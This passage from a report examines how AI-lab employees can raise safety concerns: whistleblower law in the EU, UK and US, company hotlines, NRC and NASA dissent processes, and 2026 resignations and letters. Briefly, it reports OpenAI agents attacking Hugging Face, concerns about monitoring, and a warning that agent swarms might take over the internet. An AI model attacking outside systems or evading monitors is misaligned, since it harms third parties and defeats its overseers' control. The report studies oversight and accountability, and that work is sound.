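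The EU Whistleblower Directive lets a whistleblower report inside the company or go straight to a competent authority. She can also go public if an authority has failed to take appropriate action in time or if she has reasonable grounds to fear an imminent or manifest danger to the public. Once she shows that she made a report and suffered harm, the law presumes retaliation and the employer must justify what it did. Contracts cannot remove these rights. The Directive also treats a disclosure of trade secrets as lawful if she meets its conditions and reasonably believes the disclosure is necessary to reveal the breach.

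National courts apply these rules, so procedures and compensation vary. The rules are also of limited use to the many researchers who work in California for companies that sell to Europeans. These researchers can send information to European authorities, but if their employer dismisses them, they will probably need a remedy under American law.

### Protection in the United Kingdom

British law matters particularly to staff at Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. The Employment Rights Act 1996, as amended in 1998, protects workers who reasonably believe that their disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger. These include a threat to any individual's health or safety, so the disclosure does not have to concern a breach of the law or a catastrophe.

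The act covers employees, most agency workers and some contractors, but usually not consultants who run their own businesses with the developer as a client. Workers can raise concerns with their employer or an official body on a prescribed list. They can sometimes go to the press, but the conditions for protection are stricter, and it depends partly on whether they raised the concern elsewhere first.

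An employment tribunal can award compensation without the usual upper limit, and a contract is void insofar as it forbids protected disclosures. But an employee's claim of unfair dismissal generally succeeds only if the tribunal finds that her disclosure was the main reason for the dismissal. The contributing-factor test in SB 53 is easier for an employee to satisfy. British law protects a wider range of warnings about AI than California's does, but an employer with a second plausible reason for a dismissal may find it easier to defend that dismissal in Britain.

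### One contractor under each law

Suppose a self-employed tester working for a large frontier developer finds that, with a little coaxing, its new model gives very effective advice on building conventional explosives. The Institute for Law & AI uses this danger to show the limits of SB 53. The developer releases the model and omits her finding from the system card. She tells a manager and then a government official, and the company ends her contract.

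SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a model, and forbids materially misleading statements about such risk. But conventional explosives are not on the law's list of weapons, so leaving out this finding would not necessarily break either rule. Assuming the omission breaks no other law, the table shows how she would fare if she lived and worked where each law applies.

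| Law | Does it cover her? | Does it cover this danger? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Only if she is legally an employee | No | No protection |
| California, SB 53 | No | No | No protection |
| New York, section 740 | Yes, if she employs nobody | Yes, if substantial and specific | Probable protection |
| Illinois, general law | Probably not | Yes | Probably no protection |
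| Existing federal law | No statute for AI workers | No | No protection |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as drafted | Yes | Yes, if the response was inadequate | Probable protection, if Congress passes it |
| The same bill with the proposed amendments | Yes | Yes | Protection, if Congress passes it |
| EU Directive and AI Act | Yes | Only if she reasonably suspects a breach | Uncertain |
| United Kingdom | Depends on how she works | Yes | Protection if she counts as a worker |

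She does not qualify for protection in California, both because she is a contractor and because the danger she reports is lawful and below the catastrophic threshold. Changing only one of these facts would not be enough. If the developer hired her as an employee on its safety team, the danger would still not qualify. If the model instead gave expert help with a nerve agent that could kill hundreds of people, the danger would qualify and the omission might well be illegal, but SB 53 would still exclude her as a contractor.

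An employee might reasonably but wrongly believe that the transparency rules required the company to publish the explosives finding. If she reported this as a suspected violation, SB 53 and section 1102.5 could still protect her. How she describes the problem may therefore decide whether she has any protection. A tester who writes "this is dangerous" is worse off than a colleague who writes "I think this breaks our published framework", even if both attach the same results. Few testers would know this without asking a lawyer.

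If she worked for an outside evaluator, Grassley's bill as drafted would probably give her no claim against the developer. Her employer might also be reluctant to support her, because it needs the developer's permission to test the next model. The proposed amendment would protect both her and her employer, as EU law does when they report a suspected breach.

New York's law would probably not protect her if she skipped the officials and gave her finding to a newspaper. British or EU law might, if she met the conditions for going public. In the EU she would also need reasonable grounds to suspect a breach.

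## Where can a concern be taken, and what happens to it there?

Suppose a safety tester at a large frontier developer in California plans to give a new model 100 attempts at a dangerous biology task. The model fails the first 20, and her manager stops the test because the launch is close. The draft system card says the model cannot do the task. The tester thinks 20 failures are too few to support that claim. Whether anyone acts on her concern depends a good deal on where she takes it.

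### Her manager

The manager understands the test and could fix the problem quickly by running the other 80 attempts. But the manager is also the person who stopped the test, and the tester has no anonymity. Most people start here anyway. *Call on AI Companies*, a campaign post on LessWrong, cites figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) showing that three-quarters of its whistleblower award recipients had first tried to raise the problem inside their organisation. The figures don't show how often this works, because a concern that a manager resolves never reaches the SEC.

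When a concern fails, it is usually because the person who receives it doesn't pass it on. Before the Challenger launch, Stanley Reinartz decided not to tell his superiors at NASA that Thiokol's engineers had objected. The tester can make this less likely by putting her concern in writing and asking who approved the decision. But reaching the top may not be enough, as the two OpenAI employees found when they emailed executives about monitoring.

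### The hotline that SB 53 requires

SB 53 requires large frontier developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to give covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for reporting anonymously. As Kodama and Chen explain, the report must concern either a danger to the public from a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act. The company must then update the employee monthly on its investigation and its response. Illinois' SB 315 contains a matching duty, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

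An employee can use this channel if she believes in good faith that her report describes such a danger or breach. To be protected from retaliation, she needs reasonable cause to believe it, which is a stricter test. The company could therefore have to send her monthly updates on a report for which she has no protection from retaliation. The provision also sets no deadline for the investigation, so the company could tell her every month that the report is still under review until well after the launch.

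The people who read hotline reports are often lawyers or personnel staff, who may not know whether 20 attempts are enough for a biology test. At OpenAI, the board or audit committee, the compliance and legal department and the human resources department share responsibility for whistleblowing, according to the company's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025). OpenAI said that investigators could consult its own AI experts and hide details of the case where necessary. The experts can help with the technical question, but hiding details is a weak protection for the tester. An expert can't judge the complaint without knowing that someone stopped a biology test after 20 attempts, and anyone who worked on the test could probably guess from that who had complained.

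Monthly updates also require a way to reply to people who report anonymously. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic 10 out of 10 for anonymous two-way communication and gave OpenAI, Google and Meta zero. All four had scored 10 a few months earlier in the institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025). The graders also give zero when they find no information, so the three companies may not have removed anything. If the zeros are accurate, though, it is hard to see how those companies could send an anonymous tester the updates that SB 53 requires.

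### What the developers' policies promise

OpenAI and Anthropic have published whistleblowing policies. OpenAI's covers concerns across the company and includes a hotline, the Integrity Line. Anthropic had no public policy in late 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). It has since published one that covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing severe risks.

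Google relies on a public code of conduct and internal policies. Meta's code of conduct mentions a whistleblower policy that is not public. Meta told the Future of Life Institute that it was also writing a procedure for AI risks, under which all reports would eventually reach its chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk. Both should understand a complaint about a biology test, but either might have approved the launch that the complaint concerns.

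The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, scored the policies on 29 items. It drew most of them from international standards and the EU's Whistleblower Directive, and added others about AI. The table shows the overall scores out of 10 and the items that matter most to the tester.

| Item | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
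| Overall, late 2025 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| Overall, July 2026 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Covers poor risk management, including pressure to deploy | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Covers deceiving outsiders or suppressing test results | 10 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Confirms receipt within seven days | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Has a separate channel for reports about executives | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Protects going to the press as a last resort | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
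| Measures how well the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

xAI scored 1.0 in 2026, Alibaba and Mistral 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai zero. Mistral has signed the EU's Code of Practice, under which developers agree to remind workers of their whistleblower policy every year and make it readily available to them. The code gives publication on a website as an example of how to do this, so Mistral can sign it and still keep its policy private.

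At any of the four leading companies, the tester could complain that the launch date had cut her test short. At OpenAI, she would have less support for a complaint that the system card was misleading. When the institute asked OpenAI in 2025 which concerns the company's policy explicitly covered, OpenAI selected pressure to compromise safety standards but not misleading communications about AI capabilities. She would therefore do better to describe the same facts as pressure to compromise safety standards.

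The overall scores are hard to compare, partly because they depend on what each company told the graders. Google scored almost as well as Anthropic without publishing a full policy, because the graders relied on its answers to a survey. Meta answered the 2026 survey but not the 2025 one, so its score probably improved partly because it told the graders more. The institute's reviewers also thought Meta's reasonable score on paper was "undermined by active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement".

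Publishing a policy may even lower a company's score. In late 2025 Anthropic said it broadly protected staff who went to outsiders, such as regulators or journalists, after internal channels failed. It scored 10 for protecting disclosures to the press, but the policy it then published scored zero on the same item. Another internal document may contain the protection, but a tester considering calling a reporter needs to see it in writing.

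OpenAI gave the same answer about outsiders and noted that its policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies that enforce the law. She should not treat that answer as permission to speak to a newspaper, which is not such an agency.

### Why a stated mechanism earns credit

Stelling and colleagues also graded how far developers' published safety frameworks encourage staff to speak up. Anthropic scored 90%, xAI 75% and OpenAI 25%. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, ranked OpenAI well ahead of xAI.

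The main reason is that the two groups read different documents. Stelling and colleagues looked only at the safety frameworks. In its framework, xAI promised to protect whistleblowers, including those who warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. OpenAI's framework mentioned a whistleblower policy but did not include a promise not to retaliate, which appeared only in the separate policy. The Future of Life Institute read the policies and survey answers, and found almost no detail supporting xAI's promise.

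Stelling and colleagues had good reasons to give credit for promises. A framework is a formal commitment that outsiders can quote back to the company, and grading only frameworks avoids rewarding companies just for publishing more documents. But the researchers say that they assessed whether a commitment was present, not the quality of the process behind it, and that companies may not keep their commitments. They note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although the company had promised in its framework to share test results.

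A hotline that staff trust and one that nobody has ever called would therefore get the same mark. To tell them apart, outsiders would need to know the number of reports, the share that were anonymous, how long investigations took and what the company changed as a result. *AI Companies*, the AI Whistleblower Initiative's comparison of six developers, found that none published outcomes. Such totals reveal nothing about a model, so secrecy about AI research does not explain their absence. The Future of Life Institute points out that Microsoft, Siemens and Volkswagen publish whistleblowing statistics every year.

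### The board's safety committee

A board committee can overrule the executives who set the launch date. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports from management and reverse management's decisions, and Stelling and colleagues gave it a score of 90% for these powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor of machine learning who could easily understand a tester's complaint.

Anthropic scored 25% because its May 2025 framework did not assign this work to a particular board committee. It scored 75% for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that receives the company's reports on dangerous capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic has since rewritten the framework, so these scores may be out of date.

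Directors who read in a summary that the model failed the task have no reason to ask how many attempts it made. The tester would have to write to the committee herself. OpenAI's policy has a separate channel for complaints about executives, but using it may identify her, since few people know enough to write such a letter. The committee may also read the letter too late if it does not meet before the launch.

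### Regulators in California and Brussels

SB 53 names the state attorney general and federal authorities as outside recipients for concerns. The attorney general's staff are mostly lawyers and would probably need an expert to judge whether 20 test attempts were enough. But they can subpoena the test plan and sue for a penalty if the company broke its published framework. A report that quotes the framework's promise about testing gives them a specific commitment to enforce.

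Among federal bodies, CAISI has the technical staff to understand the complaint but cannot make a developer finish the test. No federal agency has general authority over the safety of frontier models, so even a sympathetic official may have nowhere to send the complaint.

Starting in 2027, SB 53 requires the attorney general to publish an annual report with anonymized, combined information about what covered employees have reported. Outsiders should then get a first indication of whether employees use this route.

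The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models, has an online tool for whistleblowers, which Kodama and Chen recommend to laboratory staff. Whistleblowers can send documents anonymously in any official EU language, then use a secure inbox to read updates and answer questions. The tool runs on Integrity Line, the same commercial platform that OpenAI and Meta use for their hotlines, but the AI Office's staff, who don't work for the developer, read the reports.

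The AI Office also has more relevant powers than California's attorney general. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model and test it, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It could in principle run the remaining 80 attempts itself. But an investigation may take many months, and the public would be using the model in the meantime.

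### Advice from someone who sees no secrets

An intermediary is a lawyer, charity or adviser who helps a whistleblower assess a concern and pass it on safely. The tester should probably speak to one before she goes outside the company, and perhaps before she uses the hotline. Kodama and Chen also recommend this, because a lawyer can help her word a report so that the law protects it, and many do so for free. They point staff to AIWI's Contact Hub and to a list kept by the US House of Representatives.

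Four non-profits offer different kinds of help:

- **AIWI** specialises in AI. Its Third Opinion service finds independent experts to answer an insider's technical questions without learning who she is.
- **Psst** runs an encrypted "digital safe" where technology workers can leave information. Its staff look for people with similar concerns, so that nobody has to come forward alone.
- **The Signals Network** helps whistleblowers find lawyers, psychological support and safe housing, and can put them in touch with journalists.
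- **Whistleblower Aid** provides lawyers who prepare disclosures to the authorities. It represented Frances Haugen, who gave Facebook's internal research to regulators and the press in 2021.

None of these groups can compel a developer to do anything. Psst's matching also requires more than one person to leave information, so if only three people know about the shortened test, the tester may wait a long time for a match.

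An expert can be very useful without seeing anything confidential if the tester turns her concern into a general question. She might ask how much less a tester learns from 20 failures in a row than from 100. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A model that succeeds 14% of the time would fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time. A model with the same chance of failing 100 times in a row would succeed only about 3% of the time.

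The expert can therefore tell her that, at the usual 95% confidence level, the full test could have ruled out success rates above 3%, but the shortened one rules out only those above 14%. He doesn't need to know the company, the model or the task to work this out. She can then compare his answer with the company's pass mark, which only she knows. If the pass mark is 20%, the shortened test still supports the conclusion and she can drop the matter. If it is 5%, the shortened test is too weak to support the claim in the system card.

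The method works less well for concerns that are hard to explain without details. An expert would need to know something about Astra's architecture to say much about whether it makes Astra's reasoning harder to monitor. Even a general question may be revealing if few companies run the kind of test it describes, so the tester should remove anything the expert does not need.

### Legislators and journalists

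A legislator's staff will usually read the complaint first, and few of them have worked in AI. They can ask outside experts, write to the company or invite the tester to speak at a hearing. A congressional committee can issue a subpoena, but ordinary members such as Greg Casar cannot. The tester's anonymity depends largely on the staff's discretion, and a politician who wants publicity may prefer a witness who is willing to be identified.

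A newspaper can make the concern public within days. Its reporters can check documents and consult experts, but they cannot search the company's files. The usual difficulty is that details which make a whistleblower's account convincing can also identify her. Saying only that testing was rushed would protect her, but the company could easily dismiss the claim. It would be much stronger to say that testers stopped after 20 of 100 attempts, but perhaps only a dozen people know that.

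California law gives reporters strong protection against having to name a source, but a company may identify the source without them. It can search its own systems and question its staff, as OpenAI did after The Information wrote about Astra's design. SB 53 also does not protect disclosures to journalists, so going to the press is usually the riskiest route for an employee.

### How a nuclear regulator and NASA record dissent

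Hotlines are designed mainly for reporting misconduct, and the tester's manager may have done nothing improper. He may think 20 attempts were enough. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and NASA have formal processes for this kind of professional disagreement.

The NRC licenses and inspects nuclear power plants. An employee who thinks that one of its established technical positions is wrong can file a differing professional opinion:

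1. She first tries to settle the matter informally with her managers.
2. If that fails, she submits a written statement of the agency's position, her own view and what might happen if the agency does not change course.
3. A senior manager appoints a small panel that was not involved in the dispute. She can propose people for one of the places.
4. The panel investigates and reports to the senior manager, who gives her a written decision.
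5. She can appeal to a more senior official, usually the head of the agency's staff.
6. When the case is over, she can ask the NRC to publish the file, with any sensitive information removed.

The NRC also has a non-concurrence process, which lets an employee record an objection to a document before managers approve it. This process is closer to the tester's situation, because the system card is still a draft.

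Michael Peck, a former NRC inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, filed a differing professional opinion in 2013. He argued that the plant should not operate until its owner had shown that important equipment could withstand earthquakes on newly studied faults. The NRC rejected his opinion and, in 2014, his appeal. But it eventually published the file, so outside engineers could read his argument and the agency's answer. No frontier developer has published anything comparable about a disputed release.

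The senior NRC manager who decides the case may run the office whose position is disputed. Some employees have said in internal surveys that they believed dissent had harmed their careers, and a written right to disagree does not stop a manager from giving a dissenter a poor appraisal a year later.

NASA's process, adopted after the Columbia accident, is faster and starts from the disputed decision. A team member who disagrees can accept and support the decision or ask for a formal dissent. Both sides of a formal dissent write a joint statement of the facts they agree on, their positions and reasons, and their recommendations. They take it to the next level of management, and if the dissenter still disagrees, it can go as high as NASA's administrator. Engineering and safety staff have their own chains of command, separate from the managers responsible for schedule and budget, so a project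 manager cannot order them to agree.

In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery, because foam might break off its fuel tank and hit it. The administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their objections and approved the launch. He argued that if foam damaged the shuttle, its crew could shelter on the International Space Station. The two officials accepted his decision, and Discovery returned safely in July. One safe flight doesn't prove that Griffin judged the risk correctly. But he had final authority and knew who disagreed and why, unlike the officials who approved the launch of Challenger.

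### What an AI developer would have to change

NASA's process would suit a model release better than the NRC's, which can take months. The tester and her manager could write their joint statement in an hour. They would agree that the model failed all 20 attempts, that the plan called for 100, and that the result does not rule out a success rate of up to 14%. They would then disagree about whether that is good enough, and a senior scientist could settle it the same day.

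To adopt such a process, a developer would have to treat each release as a formal decision, make a named person responsible for it, and hold the launch until that person had answered any dissent in writing. Testers could not report, directly or indirectly, to the people responsible for the launch, and those people could have no say in testers' appraisals or bonuses. Dissents would have to go automatically to the board's safety committee. OpenAI already has much of this structure in its Safety Advisory Group, but Stelling and colleagues point out that the company's leaders can also make decisions without the group.

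The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the group. At NASA and the NRC, leaders can overrule a dissenter but have to give reasons. A developer is more likely to accept that rule than to give up the power to override, and the rule would still make it much harder for an executive to say later that nobody had warned him.

Publishing dissents would probably be the hardest change. The NRC is a public agency and expects outsiders to read its files, whereas a developer's lawyers would worry about how a written dissent might look in court. The developer could at least state in its system card how many formal dissents it received before release, what they were broadly about, and how it resolved them. An outside evaluator working inside the company could check this summary against the original dissents.

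Neither process is designed for anonymous use, because the dissenter has to argue her case. A developer would still need a hotline for people who are afraid to give their names.

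## When does a warning change what a developer does?

A tester can raise a concern with the right person through the right channel and still change nothing. Researchers have studied whistleblowing since the 1980s, but they know much more about who speaks up and who suffers for it than about when it works. Near and Miceli, whose definition of whistleblowing most researchers use, complained in *Effective Whistle-Blowing* (1995) that research on what makes it effective was "woefully absent".

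### Evidence from other industries

Near and Miceli called whistleblowing effective if the wrongful practice stops within a reasonable time, at least partly because someone reported it. They proposed that the outcome depends on the whistleblower, the person she tells, the wrongdoer, the wrongdoing and the organisation. They predicted that a whistleblower is more likely to succeed if she is credible and has convincing evidence and a clear legal basis for her complaint, and less likely if the organisation depends on the practice she wants to stop. They presented no sample of cases and left these predictions for other researchers to test.

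*Explaining the Whistle-Blowing Process* (1993), co-written by Terry Dworkin, brought together three sets of studies. One compared American states that had whistleblower statutes with states that had none. Another looked at people whose jobs require them to report problems, and who rely on their employer's procedures instead of the law. The statutes did not seem to make organisations respond better to reports. Procedures that organisations had designed themselves worked better for the whistleblowers and for the organisations. But a company that designs a good procedure probably wants to hear from its staff anyway, so the procedure may explain only part of the better results. The statutes also predate any law written for AI.

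The best-known study of who exposes misconduct, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010), examined all reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. According to Business Ethics (2010), there were 216 cases. The companies' own governance detected 64, and sources the study classed as external, including employees, detected the other 152. Employees were the largest external category at 17%, followed by short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, at 15%, auditors at 11% and the Securities and Exchange Commission at 7%. The full set of percentages adds up to about 100 without the 64 internal cases, so they must refer to the 152. Employees therefore exposed about 26 frauds, or 12% of the total.

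In the 2009 version of the paper, Dyck and colleagues concluded that access to information and the prospect of a reward each made people significantly more likely to blow the whistle. A better reputation was generally a weak incentive, except for journalists covering large cases. In an earlier draft, they found that rewards for exposing fraud against the government increased detection without producing more frivolous lawsuits. Of the named employees who exposed a fraud, 82% alleged that they had lost their job, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. The study cannot include frauds that nobody discovered, and it records who exposed each fraud but not whether the company behaved better afterwards.

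In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. The data came from NAVEX, which sells hotline systems, and covered 2004 to 2017, as Welch explained in Security Magazine. Companies that received more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits, according to U4, an anti-corruption research centre. The researchers also measured how much detail staff gave and how often managers followed up, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*.

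This is a correlation. Staff who trust their managers may report more problems, and those managers may also give people fewer reasons to sue. The correlation is still hard to reconcile with the fear that an active hotline causes trouble.

### What carries over to lawful dangers?

The finding about access applies most easily here, because people cannot report a danger they do not know about, whether or not it is illegal. The finding about money is the hardest to apply, since governments usually pay rewards out of the money they recover, and they recover nothing from a company that has broken no law. Short sellers profit by exposing a fraud that has inflated a company's share price, but a model could endanger the public for a long time without reducing its developer's profits.

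Near and Miceli's predictions are discouraging for someone who reports a danger that breaks no law. She has no legal basis for her complaint, and if she wants a release delayed, she is asking the developer to give up something it depends on. It is also harder to tell whether she succeeded than it is with a fraud, which either stops or continues, because people can argue indefinitely about whether a company has slowed down enough.

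Stubben and Welch's method could work for AI because a hotline can take reports about lawful dangers. But a lawful danger may never lead to a fine or a lawsuit, so a researcher could not use their measures of success and would need to count something else, such as the tests a developer repeated or the releases it delayed after a report.

### The AI cases compared

The table compares the main AI cases on the three conditions from the Challenger inquiry (expertise, access and visibility) and on how specific and checkable each warning was. The last column records what happened after each warning, which may have had other causes.

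| Warning | Expertise | Access | Visibility | Specific and checkable? | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit contracts, May 2024 | Little needed | Former staff had the documents | High, through Vox | Yes | OpenAI dropped the clause within a week |
| Jan Leike's resignation, May 2024 | High | High until he left | 6.1 million views | Partly; he gave no figures | No known increase in computing power for safety |
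| GPT-4o's week of tests, July 2024 | High | High | National newspaper | Yes | OpenAI promised more time |
| Mrinank Sharma's resignation, February 2026 | High | High until he left | About 1 million views | No | Nothing known |
| Zoë Hitzig's resignation, February 2026 | High on economics | High until she left | National newspaper | Partly | Nothing known |
| Two OpenAI employees' emails on monitoring, 2026 | Not public | High | None until September | Yes, for anyone with the emails and logs | Nothing at the time; new monitors after the attack |
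| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July 2026 | High | Varied | High | A request, not a factual claim | Executives backed "pacing" in September |
| METR and Redwood's report, August 2026 | High | Six days with OpenAI's logs | High | Yes | Executives cited the attack when they called for slower progress |
| Jacob Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | High on training models | Four months at Anthropic, longer at OpenAI | Over 150 million views | Mostly no | Executives called for slower progress four days later |
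| Korbak, Balesni and Wang's letter, October 2026 | High | High until OpenAI dismissed them | High | Yes, as recommendations | OpenAI agreed, then signed with four evaluators |

The last row probably overstates the dissenters' influence. Before the three wrote their letter, OpenAI had already promised to bring in outside evaluators, and it might well have signed the same agreements without the letter.

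### Coxon and the group chat

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old specialist in pretraining (the first and largest stage of building a model), announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic for a total of three years. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that the developers' own staff sincerely thought AI might wipe out humanity before 2030. The post had more than 150 million views when Fortune (2026) reported on it two days later.

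He revealed very little that was secret. Axios called him a whistleblower, but he told its reporter that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that a company under pressure to race would later have to "cut corners" or skip steps in its oversight. He thought both companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, though The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he did not call it fake. He named no test, date or decision that an investigator could start from.

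Coxon's claim about what his colleagues believed was easy to check, however, because they could confirm or deny it. "Jacob took the group chat public," one Anthropic employee wrote in a private discussion quoted in a New York Times report that The Irish Times reprinted. "It's what we've all been saying," wrote another. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that he found these replies more shocking than the resignation. A company can less easily dismiss a departing engineer as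 an eccentric when the head of one of its safety teams says he is right.

AI workers then urged senior leaders to pause development until they had proper safeguards, six people told the Times. At a staff meeting that week, Altman said OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon backed him. In Washington, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, called for a new agency to regulate AI.

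### Was it Coxon or Hugging Face?

The gap was only four days, and Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to Mint's *'World has to work together...'*. But he added that Coxon had been criticising the industry as a whole and had called Anthropic its most responsible company.

But by the executives' own accounts, the change came earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few months". He gave two reasons: AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, partly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció*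 (2026) notes that the essay never names Coxon. The omission proves little about Coxon's influence, since a chief executive has reasons not to credit a critic who has just resigned.

Altman replied that pacing had been "a primary topic" of discussions at OpenAI "in recent weeks", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. If that is accurate, the discussions must have begun before Coxon's post. In August, three weeks before Coxon became known outside the industry, OpenAI had also announced that it had paused some training.

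The Hugging Face reports affected Coxon too. He told The Wall Street Journal that METR's report had been something of a "holy s—" moment for him, and he resigned less than two weeks after it appeared. The reports therefore reached the executives both directly and through him. Someone who looked only at the dates in September would attribute all of the reports' influence to Coxon.

Public opinion had also changed. Lichtenberg reports that by September, 64% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building data centres quickly was not a good thing, and large majorities in other polls opposed having one nearby. Politicians of both parties already had reasons to criticise the industry. Alberto adds a commercial explanation in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic were so far ahead of their competitors that they could call for a slowdown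 without much fear of losing their position.

The attack and the reports on it probably did more than Coxon to change executives' minds. Without his post, Amodei would still have had both reasons he gave. But Coxon made the subject urgent and public, and made it much easier for colleagues to speak under their own names. Amodei might otherwise have published later, and Altman and Musk might have felt less need to agree within hours.

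The practical results were modest. Anthropic could take only the first of the three steps in Amodei's essay on its own. That step was to admit outside evaluators who could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could still remove sensitive information, but it could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The other steps required cooperation, first between companies and then between governments. The companies feared that an agreement to slow down might break competition law, so Amodei asked for an exemption.

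On 30 November Amodei announced two further measures (Parekh 2026, *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days absurdly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach a dangerous level, in which case the waits would total 84 days. Amodei himself called the wait a "first small step" and an experiment, and a company that waits alone gives its competitors time to catch up. The six-week delay is the more substantial measure because it postpones the next model itself.

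### Two resignations in February

Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team seven months before Coxon left. His post warning that "the world is in peril" reached about a million people in two days. Zoë Hitzig, an economist and researcher at OpenAI, resigned the same week. She explained in the New York Times that she objected to the company's decision to put advertising in ChatGPT. Journalists treated the departures as part of one story, as in Barrett (2026), *AI safety shake-up*, although Hitzig's complaint was about how OpenAI made its money.

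There is no public sign that either resignation changed what the companies did. Sharma did not identify a decision that Anthropic could reverse, so it is hard to say what success would have looked like. Hitzig objected to OpenAI's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT, and any user can see whether it carries them. But she was asking OpenAI to give up a source of income, and Near and Miceli expected whistleblowers to fail in that situation.

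Sharma and Coxon left the same company in the same year with similarly general warnings. Coxon was the newer employee, yet his post got at least 100 times as many views. The Hugging Face attack happened between their departures. Opinion polls also turned against data centres around the time Sharma left, slightly too late for him to benefit. Coxon's colleagues endorsed his claims under their own names.

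Luck may explain some of the rest. Lichtenberg cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who described an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it themselves. Something as trivial as which accounts share a post first can start one. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's huge audience is no reason to think he was better informed than Sharma. Sharma and Hitzig may also have made later dissent easier in ways nobody recorded. Employees considering whether to speak in September had at least seen other people do it.

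### What numbers add

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, describes this as a call to prepare for a possible slowdown. That is a milder request than asking for an immediate slowdown, which probably explains why so many senior people could sign.

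The letter hardly targeted OpenAI. Altman called it "very important" and said the company had taken part in its "language", according to reporters' notes reproduced in thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*. An employee who signs a text that her chief executive approves of takes little risk, and management can more easily accept what it says. The letter still helped in one respect, because each company says it can't slow down alone, and a list of names from several companies is some evidence that its rivals' staff would support a joint slowdown.

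Signing in large numbers also protects people, because a company that could dismiss three researchers would find it very hard to dismiss a tenth of its staff. But a thousand signatures are weaker evidence than a thousand independent judgments, because the signatories work together, read the same reports and can see who has already signed. In an information cascade, people stop weighing their own evidence and follow the crowd, so the last few hundred names may add almost no evidence. A statement that so many people will sign also has to be general. Nobody could have gathered 1,100 signatures for a claim about one particular test, because only a few people would have known whether it was true.

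Since September some staff have tried to organise more permanently. Pamela Mishkin, the former OpenAI employee who later criticised the October dismissals, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff two days after Coxon's post. Its founders want to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin advised people thinking of leaving to consider "how to use your leverage in staying". This is sensible advice, because employees can resign only once and lose access to the evidence when they do. So far the coalition has not publicly won a concession from any developer.

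### Collective action under US labour law

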